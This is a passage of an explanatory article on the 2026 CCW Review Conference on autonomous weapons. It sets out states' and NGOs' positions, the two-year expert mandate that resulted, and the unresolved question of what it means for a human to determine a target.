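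Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. It argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that they could reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Russia also regards the CCW as the best forum and considers discussion elsewhere counterproductive. The CCW decides by consensus, so Russia can block proposals there that it could not block in a forum that votes by majority.

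China supports developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain called for a new mandate that would preserve the consensus reached in September. Türkiye was ready to accept the report but opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

Supporters of a treaty thought the text weak but sufficient to begin negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned against weakening it further. Bangladesh argued that states limit a weapon when doing so makes them safer, and that they should act quickly because new technology could overtake what they had already agreed.

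By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 were about 55% of the convention's 128 parties, a majority but far from consensus. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

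The ICRC wants a binding treaty with stricter rules than the September text. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also wants to prohibit those with unpredictable effects. Under its proposals, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge or a lorry can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but a sensor can hardly detect that use from the object's shape.

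Under these proposals, who determined the target would matter much more. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, the gun in the village would be unlawful when it chose the man itself. But if the soldier's approval counted as determining the target, the same gun would be lawful with an "accept" button and a two-second limit. A treaty that included the ICRC's ban would therefore also need to define what counts as a human's choice.

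### Two more years

The Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The government experts have two more years to develop an instrument and can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded states that, the month before, 163 of them had called in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument.

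The gap between those 163 states and the 76 that Human Rights Watch counted may be partly due to the word "instrument", which can also mean a political declaration. The new mandate uses the same word. It requires the experts to produce an instrument, which goes further than another round of discussion, but it postpones the question on which Russia and Austria disagree most.

If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, states will still need consensus to adopt it, and it will bind only those that join. States could use the two years before then to settle what it means to determine a target. A few worked cases would help, such as a convoy that scatters, a list approved with one click, and a soldier who accepts a mark on someone he cannot see. Delegations that agree on the word "determine" might classify these cases differently, and it would be better to discover that before the word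 appears in a treaty.
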